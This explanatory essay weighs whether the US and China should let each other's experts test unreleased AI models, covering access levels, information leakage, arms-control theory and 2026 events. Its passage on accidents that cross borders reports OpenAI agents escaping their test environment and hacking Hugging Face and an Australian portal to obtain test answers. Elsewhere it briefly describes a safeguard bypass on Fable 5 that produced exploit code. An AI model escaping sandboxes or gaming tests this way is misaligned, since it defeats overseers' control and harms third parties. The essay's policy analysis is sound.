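# The Security Cost of Letting a Rival State's Experts Test AI Models

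## What a test involves and what can leak

Safety testers examine an AI model to find out what harm it could do and whether its safeguards hold. Most of the models they test are large language models, which read text, write text or computer code, and can also act as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In some tests, the testers run a fixed set of tasks and count the successes. In red-teaming, they deliberately try to make the model fail or do harm, for instance by coaxing it into writing a working cyberattack. Developers test their own models, and governments have begun to do so as well. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, according to the German broadcaster DW.

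Testing gets harder when the tester works for a rival of the government that the model's owner is under. A test gives the rival evidence that it cannot get from a press release. It also gives skilled and possibly hostile people access to a valuable model, and they will learn things that the owner would rather keep secret. The most important rivals at present are the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models.

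### Why a state would want to test a rival's model

The plainest reason is fear of attack. Officials in Beijing worry about the cyber abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. They see it as a potential offensive weapon and question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times article *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, in August 2026. American officials have the same worry about Chinese AI. They have pointed to reports that attackers used Chinese AI tools in cyberattacks, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

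Accidents are another reason to let a rival test models. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the US government would have had to persuade China that nobody had ordered the attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how either government could give such an assurance. A government that had already seen the model misbehave in tests would at least have evidence beyond the rival's denial.

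Asking a model's owner is not a substitute for testing, because the owner has every reason to make the model sound safe, and even an honest owner can be wrong. What a test finds depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do, so a developer that tries less hard will sincerely report a weaker model. Competent people also interpret the same finding differently. When Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Mythos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to officials that the bypass was narrow and fell short of a full jailbreak, meaning a general defeat of the safeguards. The White House acted against the model anyway, as Fortune recounted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A foreign government has less reason than the White House to take an American company's word about its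 own model.

So far, the two states have had few ways to check each other's promises. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). TechRadar reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

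### The levels of access

How much a test proves and how much it reveals depend first on what the host lets the testers access. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs the text so far through its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to compute a score called a logit for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The developer adds safeguards by training the model further to refuse dangerous requests, and often by using separate filters to screen the questions and answers.

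The lowest level of access is the public product, which anyone with an account can query within its safeguards, usage limits and terms of use. The next level is query access to an unreleased model. Testers still see only the model's outputs, not its internals, so people also call this black-box access. But they can use the model before the public does, and may test a version that the public never gets.

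The host may then switch the safeguards off. Testers ask for this because a refusal is ambiguous. If a tester requests the steps for breaking into a water utility's control system and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards work on that wording, but not whether the model could have supplied the steps. Its answer without the safeguards shows whether it can, or at least gives better evidence. But for the length of the test, the tester can also use a tool that the developer thought too dangerous to sell in that form.

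Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token, so they show the alternatives as well as the token that appears in the answer. If the model wrote something harmless but gave the first word of a dangerous answer a one-in-five chance, a tester with logits can see that a few more attempts would probably have produced it. Raw reasoning, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that many models write before answering. Testers read it for signs that a model behaved well because it recognised the test. It is also a step-by-step record of how the model solves problems, which would be useful to a competitor.

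In fine-tuning, the tester trains the model further on examples the tester chooses, which changes the weights. It might use a few thousand solved hacking exercises and then measure the model's hacking ability again, to estimate how good at hacking a thief or a determined customer could make the model. The tester can submit the examples while the training runs on the developer's machines, so the developer does not have to hand over the weights.

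Deeper access can expose a model's activations and weights. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers examine them for patterns that don't appear in the output, such as an internal difference between answers the model treats as true and answers it treats as false. Anyone who can read all the activations can also see how many layers the model has and how wide they are. The weights are the model itself, so anyone with a copy can run it, remove its safeguards and retrain it indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall it.

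Presence on site, in the developer's offices or data centre, comes last because it exposes staff, buildings and hardware as well as the model. It doesn't require the other levels of access, however. A host could seat foreign testers at a locked-down terminal in its own building, give them only query access, and let no transcript leave the room. It could also send the weights abroad on a disk without hosting a visit.

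### What can leak

Six sorts of thing can escape through a test.

- The model's design and training data: with enough answers and logits a tester may be able to calculate the size of one of the model's layers, or get the model to recite passages that show which texts the developer trained it on.
- Copied abilities: a tester could save thousands of good answers to hard programming problems and train a model at home on them, a technique called distillation, which US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of using on American models and which The Straits Times, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reports that China denies.
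- Knowledge of what the frontier can do: a tester who sees the model find an unknown flaw in a common operating system learns that the feat is possible, and so worth spending money on, without learning how the developer achieved it.
- Ways to break the model: a phrasing that gets past the safeguards during the test may work on the released product as well, and the tester can keep it back instead of reporting it.
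- The layout of the developer's systems: inspectors in a data centre could gather details of the installed hardware and its vulnerabilities, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues warned in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).
- The tester's own secrets: from a long run of questions about one nerve agent, or one make of pipeline controller, the host can infer what the tester's government knows and what it fears.

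The last item means that both sides can learn and benefit from a test. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials favoured talks on AI safety partly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If talks provide that insight, hands-on testing should provide more.

Only some of these leaks grow with the level of access. The first successful query reveals that a model can do something new. Copying the model takes many queries, and seeing its raw reasoning probably makes copying more efficient. A tester who never visits the data centre won't learn its layout. Even the lowest level of access exposes the tester's own secrets, because the host's machines process every question and can record it unless the two sides have arranged a way to prevent this.

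### Marginal leakage

A list of possible leaks is a poor measure of a test's security cost, because the rival may already know much of what is on the list. Marginal leakage is what the rival learns from test access beyond what it could have learned by the same date from public products and documents.

A customer in Singapore who pays for a public chatbot and asks it to find the flaw in a piece of network software gets an answer or a refusal. The customer learns what any other subscriber can, which is how well the model reads code, how fast it is and roughly which requests it refuses. A foreign tester might make the same request of the developer's next model, still unreleased and with its safeguards off, and get a working exploit. The marginal leakage would then be the exploit, the knowledge that the developer has reached this level, and the record of how the model got there. It would not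 include the fact that the company's models read code well, because a subscription would have revealed that.

How much a test reveals beyond what outsiders can already learn depends on the model. If a developer has already published a model's weights, a foreign test gives away almost nothing about the model, though the tester still reveals its questions. If the developer plans to release the model in a month, part of the leak is only a month's head start. The lasting part is whatever the released version won't show, such as how the model behaves without safeguards. A test gives away more about a model the developer never plans to release, because outsiders could otherwise learn much less about it.

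Governments also affect the baseline, meaning what a rival could learn without a test, and they have recently been lowering it. DW reported that Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, an unusual step because American export controls had until then mainly targeted chips and hardware. Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and are capable of hacking, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). When such rules work, they increase the marginal leakage from a test, because the tester's colleagues at home can learn less by ordinary means. But they may not work well. Anthropic told reporters that it prohibits use of its products from within China, yet American agencies accuse Chinese firms of harvesting American models' output on a large scale. If the accusation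 is right, the practical baseline for a Chinese tester is much higher than the terms of service suggest.

### Four kinds of risk

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of twenty-two researchers from universities and policy institutes, identified four risks a state takes when it works with a rival on technical AI safety.

The first risk is that joint work advances the global frontier of AI capability, which a state may dislike even if everyone gains equally. Some safety methods, such as training a model on human feedback, make a model more useful as well as safer. The second is a differential advance, in which the rival gains more than its partner. The third is exposure of sensitive information about strategic technology other than AI. For example, researchers studying how an AI model might attack a country's digital infrastructure may need to know that infrastructure in detail. The fourth is that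 the project gives a partner an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a backdoor, a hidden way in, in a system it reached through the project.

The paper then considers how these dangers apply to four areas of work: verification mechanisms (procedures for confirming claims about an AI system), shared protocols and best practices, shared infrastructure, and evaluations. It says cooperation is harder on evaluations and infrastructure, but that states need not avoid either.

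Evaluations mainly raise the last three risks. A good evaluation of a dangerous ability includes techniques for eliciting it, which a rival can apply directly to its own models. The paper's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple prompt that improved results on many tasks and which some developers later added to their models' standing instructions. A numerical test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a target to train towards. Tests of cyberattack ability may require sensitive knowledge of cyberattacks. Joint testing may also involve giving the partner privileged access to the evaluation systems and the models under test, either of which the partner could compromise. The risks are smaller when the subject is less sensitive, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, or when the two sides only write test questions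 together.

Verification is less likely to leak sensitive information because it can start from a claim the developer has already made. Checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, as it says it did, requires only a yes or no, whereas asking what data it used is open-ended and the answer may be a trade secret. The two sides can therefore limit verification to claims that both already know. There are exceptions, including the data-centre inspectors, and a partner might also build a flaw into the verification tool to fake compliance later. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know.

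This ranking is based on argument, since the paper doesn't measure leaks, and it covers research that rivals do together. Testing of one state's secret model by another state's experts would be at the difficult end of the evaluation category, because the whole purpose of the visit is to get privileged access to the model. The ranking is still a fair guide to which areas official contact has covered. The paper's example of joint testing between governments involves two allies. The AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024.

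As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China is known to have let the other's official experts test an unreleased model. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments agreed in September on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Ahead of the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would be an exchange of methods, with each country still testing its own models, and it belongs with the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues thought easier.

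## The case for refusing a rival access

On 26 September 2026, as Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended, President Trump told reporters that he did not want to share American AI with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. He was talking about AI in general, not testers, but the same reasoning applies to them. If one country's models are better, experts from the country that is behind will learn more than they reveal.

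Some American developers are just as wary. Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services since 2025 on national security grounds, and Amodei has called China's Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments, according to The Business Times. A company that won't sell a Chinese firm a subscription has little reason to show an unreleased model to the Chinese government's experts. The distrust is mutual. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the same reporters that American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. Chinese experts testing an American model would have the same worry.

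Protecting a lead that lasts a few months justifies less secrecy than protecting one that lasts years, and Trump's figure for the lead is his own estimate. A more general argument for refusal doesn't depend on who is ahead.

### Transparency against security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse arms inspections because of what inspectors would learn besides whether the state is complying. People who check that a military base holds no banned weapons, for example, also learn things that would help their own side attack it. Rivals could in principle save money by agreeing on the outcome that arming would produce, and the usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a state that means to comply could prove it by letting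 inspectors go anywhere at any time.

Their model has two states. State B could build a new weapon, and state A wants to be sure that it doesn't. In each round, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to let A's monitors in, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest secretly in the weapon. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A detects it with probability τ, which is higher if B has let the monitors in. A can also stop bargaining and turn to war, sanctions or an arms race.

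For a deal to hold, B must do at least as well by complying as by cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

On the left, S is what the deal saves both sides in the costs of arming and conflict, and it is the most that A can offer B as a reward. A can withdraw the reward only if it learns that B cheated, either because the weapon works and everyone finds out (probability λ) or because the attempt fails but A detects it anyway (probability τ(1 − λ)). On the right, W is what a conflict would be worth to B once it had the weapon, and V is what B gets after A has caught and punished it. B's temptation to cheat is W − V times the chance of success, less the cost of trying. The discount factor δ, a little below 1, makes the next round count for slightly less than this one. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum for τ.

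The security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring. The more A's monitors see, the better A would do in a war or an arms race against B. Past some level, A would gain more by using the information than by keeping the deal, and B, foreseeing this, won't allow that much monitoring. Any level between the minimum and the maximum will support a deal, but if the minimum is above the maximum, no level will. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring didn't give A this advantage, some level of it would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

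### A worked example

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how reliable the tests must be to deter cheating. Suppose a state promises that its companies won't build an AI model that can shut down power grids, and a rival asks to test their models to check. The host would gain 30 from building one in secret if it got away with it, and lose 20 if the testers found out. If the tests catch cheating with probability p, the expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − p) − 20p, which falls to zero at p = 0.6. The tests therefore need at least a 60% chance of catching a cheat to remove the incentive.

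Keeping the deal is worth 10 to the rival whose experts run the tests. Breaking it and exploiting what they learned is worth 2, plus an amount that grows with their access. More access also gives a test a higher chance, p, of detecting cheating by the host, and the rival can't rely on a test with p below 0.6. If access leaks information slowly, breaking the deal might be worth 2 + 10p. The rival then prefers to keep the deal as long as p is no higher than 0.8, so any test with p between 0.6 and 0.8 suits both sides. If access leaks information twice as fast, breaking the deal is worth 2 + 20p, which reaches 10 at p = 0.4. The host then can't safely allow any test the rival could rely on, so there is no deal.

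Two changes could make testing workable in the second case. Someone might design a test that leaks less for the same chance of detection, or the two sides might agree on a promise that is less tempting to break. If a secret model were worth only 10 to the host, a one-in-three chance of detection would deter it, and any test with a detection chance between 33% and 40% would work. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a treaty allowing a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because cheating would change the balance of power less.

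### Where AI models fall

Inspections leak more when other secrets lie close to what the inspectors check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into weapons, which could take them into many military bases. They also expect limits on warships to be easier than limits on equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and doesn't look like anything civilian.

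Someone who favours refusal can argue that the case is stronger for AI, because the model being tested is itself the secret. A tester will usually establish that a model can find unknown flaws in an operating system by getting it to find some, and will then know those flaws. If testers had unrestricted access to the model, it is hard to see how secrets could be kept from leaking quickly.

Some historical evidence supports refusing a rival access. A 1951 CIA report recommended limiting inspections to protect American information, although its analysts thought only inspections could assure Soviet compliance. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspection because it would have revealed how far Britain's stocks of war material had dwindled. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections, but their talks on armies and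 air forces failed.

Iraq is the most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The sites it kept them out of were mostly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. But senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and this misreading contributed to the invasion of 2003. A state that turns testers away protects its secrets, but its rival may then assume the worst about what it is hiding.

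The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a more hopeful precedent. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections of its own sites. In the second round, American officials proposed intrusive inspection of a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals had resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The expected leak therefore depended partly on how engineers designed the inspection and partly on estimates from people with reasons to exaggerate. AI companies may also have reasons to exaggerate how much a test would reveal.

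Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in three settings that cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but this does not prove that the trade-off decided the outcome in each. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home object because any inspection mild enough to be safe is too weak to convince them. Their model also leaves out what the host learns from the tester's questions. Because the host learns from them, an AI test is less one-sided than an inspection of a missile factory, but the tester also has a reason to hold back.

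### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government went well beyond refusing testers and shut foreigners out of two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national.

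The directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the text in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

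Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but Anthropic understood the concern to be the bypass that Amazon had found. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, which would make the marginal leakage close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

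Officials may have had a second reason. One unnamed source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to the news site Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautioned that almost everything in the public record was second-hand, and much of it came from parties with a stake in how people understood the affair.

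Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying he had evaluated the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would end up with someone else, and judged the safeguards appropriate, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models became unavailable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised US government evaluators early access to its most capable future models, with company engineers working alongside them.

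The department had acted quickly and largely alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### A foreign tester's legal position

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", treated as if the technology had been sent to that person's home country. Companies were used to applying this rule to technical data and source code, but Lutnick's letter applied it to the use of a model. On that reading, a transfer can take place while the model and the user are both in the United States, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* pointed out.

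Under such an order, a host would need a licence even if Chinese experts worked at a locked terminal in San Francisco. Having an American operate the terminal for them might not help. An analysis in The National Law Review warned that the order could also cover foreign staff who use a controlled model indirectly, for example through an office tool that forwards their requests. The developer would have to apply for the licence and would face the penalties, so no company could agree to a foreign test on its own authority. The requirement applied to allies as well as rivals. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to red-team Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet its British staff would have needed a licence to go on testing.

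A team from Beijing would probably find it harder to get permission. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the legal grounds Lutnick cited include a rule against exports that risk reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Chinese officials best qualified to judge how well a model can hack are likely to work for or alongside such users.

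The directive is weaker support for refusal than it first appears. It responded to a jailbreak, did not concern testers, and lasted less than three weeks. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The lawyers writing in Mondaq said that treating access to a model as an export was novel, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog said it was unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Hoefer asked whether the export would be the weights, the computation or the capability. The answer would matter for test design. If the export is the model's outputs, a test that released only "pass" or "fail" would export almost nothing, but if it is access to the capability, even that test might need a licence.

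Lutnick's second letter also weakens the case for a blanket refusal. It covered the foreign employees of the approved organisations, so the same law used to shut out every foreigner could also be used to let in selected ones. A government could license a visiting team of testers in much the same way.

### Chinese requests for Mythos

Chinese interest in Anthropic's model began before the directive. At a conference in Singapore in the spring of 2026, an employee of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's representatives for access to Mythos, and the company declined. The New York Times broke the story, and Keegan's *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* summarised it. Officials in Washington suspected that the request was an attempt to get the model for the Chinese government. When Beijing later complained about Anthropic's refusal, it too was concerned with using the model. Nobody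 has reported that the think tank employee or Beijing proposed a safety test.

Those who favour refusal can argue that the difference between testing a model and using it would hardly matter, because both require the same access and involve many of the same questions. If a Chinese expert has Mythos search a Chinese power company's software for flaws, the results are evidence about the model, but they also help the power company and may reveal flaws that American utilities share.

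But an innocent request would look the same. Keegan notes that the US Treasury had scrambled to get access to Mythos to strengthen its defences before a wider release. A Chinese bank or ministry would have had the same reason to ask.

### The unequal exchange

Making access mutual, so that each state's experts test the other's models, would benefit the two countries unequally because they release their models differently. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek often publish their weights, whereas much of the American industry keeps the weights private and sells access to the models. An American laboratory can therefore already get every level of access to a published Chinese model except presence on site, without approval from anyone in Beijing. When Anthropic wanted to know whether other models could match what Amazon had got out of Fable 5, the models it tried included Kimi K2.7, from the Beijing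 company Moonshot AI.

Suppose ten American experts spent a month with a published DeepSeek model while ten Chinese experts spent a month with Mythos 5. The Americans would learn little they could not have learned by downloading the model. The Chinese would be working with a model that almost nobody in their country could legitimately use, and probably a stronger one, since open Chinese models typically lag behind the best American systems. Although the terms would be equal, nearly all the additional leakage would come from the American side. An American negotiator could reasonably ask what the United States was getting in return.

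One reply is that the two countries need not exchange access to the same kinds of models. Washington could ask to test models that Chinese companies have not released, or systems built for the Chinese state, neither of which can be studied by downloading published weights. China might refuse, for much the same reasons as America.

The imbalance may not last either. Some American developers, including OpenAI, publish weights for some of their models, and Beijing has become more cautious about Chinese developers doing the same. In August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, proposed releasing future models in tiers, with access depending on how powerful and risky they are. If China adopted such a system and held back its strongest models, American experts would need Chinese permission to test them, and exchanging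 access would require both sides to give something up.

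## The case for admitting a rival's experts

It is hard to find anyone who argues in print that the United States or China should let the other's officials test its unreleased models. Advocates of US-China cooperation on AI safety usually ask for less. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supports "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on the problem at home. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two sides exchange testing protocols and red-teaming techniques. Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance, said that in an ideal world the two sides would "build common standards around pre-release testing", according to Aaj News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026).

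A supporter of direct access can still build a case from what these authors and others already believe. Most of what a tester sees will soon be on sale, and the rest loses its value within months. Governments trust their own experts more than a rival's report. An unsafe model can also do damage on both sides of the Pacific.

### Models that will soon be public

American vetting before release lasts up to a month, so a Chinese team admitted for the same period would get access only a few weeks before paying customers abroad.

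The model would soon be available in China as well. American companies ban Chinese users, but researchers there commonly reach American models through proxies, services abroad that pass their requests on. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, says the Chinese authorities have implicitly tolerated this, though they recently told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance.

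In July 2026, US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the accusation is true, Moonshot copied a model that Anthropic was selling to the public, so turning away foreign testers would not have stopped it.

Testers are also easier to watch than customers. The host knows their names and can record every question, limit how many they ask and end the visit, while a developer often can't tell who is behind a proxy account. But a supervised visit wouldn't shut down the proxy accounts, so whatever leaked from the test would add to what already leaks through them.

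The argument depends on the tester seeing the same product that the public will get. But if the rival can buy the model in a month, its experts could wait and test it then. One reason not to wait is that some harm happens before release or can't be undone after it.

### How quickly a secret loses its value

Some of what a tester learns would not come out through a public release. Supporters of access can reply that this knowledge won't stay valuable for long, because other developers will soon build models that can do the same things. The best evidence of how soon is the time open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. Once an open-weight model can do something, it is no longer a secret that AI can do it.

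Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as that day's lag.

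The scores are uncertain, so Epoch used a statistical test to decide whether one model was "significantly better" than another. It repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated every model's score each time. By its lenient standard, an open model had caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

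Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, had scored 153.5, so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind when it came out. Under the lenient standard, Epoch could still count the two as level if Kimi beat Gemini in one sample out of twenty.

Epoch gives two reasons why four months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may come from outside companies that host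 open models and run them badly.

Doubling Epoch's figure gives about eight months. That is within the range of six to nine months that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave for the American lead in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. It is less than the year or more that Trump claimed in September.

Even on the higher figures, most of what a tester could learn about a model's general abilities would be out of date within a year. The host's loss depends on how much sooner the rival catches up. If the rival would match the model in six months without access and in five months with it, the test shortens the host's lead by one month. That is a small loss compared with a permanent one, but it is a sixth of the host's lead. A month would matter much less to a country two years ahead. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China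 on AI Security* (2025) makes a similar point, that "a technical lead of even just months" could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up.

The estimate has another weakness as a guide to policy. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, as US officials allege, the lag is short partly because secrets leak. Better secrecy would then lengthen it, so a host can't cite the short lag as proof that secrecy is pointless. The index also compares only what models can do, not how developers built them. A new training method could stay secret and useful long after another company had matched the results by spending more on computing.

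### Whose tests a government believes

If Washington sent Beijing a report saying that an American model could not disable a power grid, Chinese officials would want to know who had tested it. Lee and Hedlin say in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 essay, that the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September appears to leave most safety testing to the companies themselves. The main federal testing agency has an annual budget of only $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. The Chinese government requires safety tests, but several ministries and agencies share the oversight, and no specialised central body is responsible for the tests. An American report would therefore rest largely on the word of the company selling the model, and a Chinese one might come from an office that American officials had never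 dealt with.

During the Cold War, the superpowers handled a similar problem by measuring some of each other's nuclear tests. In 1988, American scientists measured an explosion at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. This Joint Verification Experiment helped progress on arms control, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The later START treaties, which cut the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, required intensive mutual monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses these treaties as a model for checking AI projects between states that don't trust each other.

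The Joint Verification Experiment is probably the closest precedent for admitting a rival's experts, since each side let the other's scientists onto one of its most sensitive sites. But those scientists only had to measure the size of an explosion. Finding out what an AI model could do in the wrong hands is a much more open-ended task, which would require testers to explore.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but gave the host some control over the visit. The host could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or insist that the visitors use an aircraft the host supplied. A country hosting a rival's AI testers could similarly supply the computers. Such arrangements don't always last, though. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

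Visiting experts will convince their own government more than any report from the host would, but the host can still fool them. They would need some way to know that the model they were testing was the one the host meant to use.

### Accidents that cross borders

Daniel Castro, an American technology policy analyst, wrote in the state newspaper China Daily that "Neither the US nor China benefits if the other side makes a mistake" in handling the dangers of advanced models. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) concluded that the two countries should cooperate on detecting risks, evaluating models and responding to incidents. He worried that a major failure anywhere would bring a global backlash and heavy restrictions on both countries' companies.

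The incidents of 2026 have made this less hypothetical. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on two models, one of them unreleased. Sherman (2026) reports in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the models found a flaw in the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the tests. Both companies are American, so the attack did not cross a border between rivals. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times, and they could as easily have reached a Chinese one.

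China's models give the United States a similar reason to worry. Industry observers told Reuters that many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training and concentrate on making their models more capable. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, warned at a conference in Shanghai in July that nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

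If American experts tested a Chinese model a month before its release and found that it gave good instructions for making a pathogen, the developer could still hold the model back or fix it. This is the best answer to the objection that America would get little from testing Chinese models because it can download so many of them.

It is less clear whether foreign testers would have prevented the incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face attack began during a test run by OpenAI, whose staff knew the models better than any visitor could. Adding a foreign team, perhaps working with safeguards off, would give a model more chances to escape. The incidents are good evidence that both countries have a stake in the safety of each other's models, but weaker evidence that sending testers is the way to make those models safer.

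### Permissive action links

In the best-known case of a state helping its main rival with safety, the United States shared the basic design of its permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, at one of the most dangerous points in the Cold War. These coded locks, which the United States developed around 1960, prevent a thief or a rogue officer from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. A Soviet missile fired by an officer acting alone would have killed as many Americans as one fired on orders from Moscow, so the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

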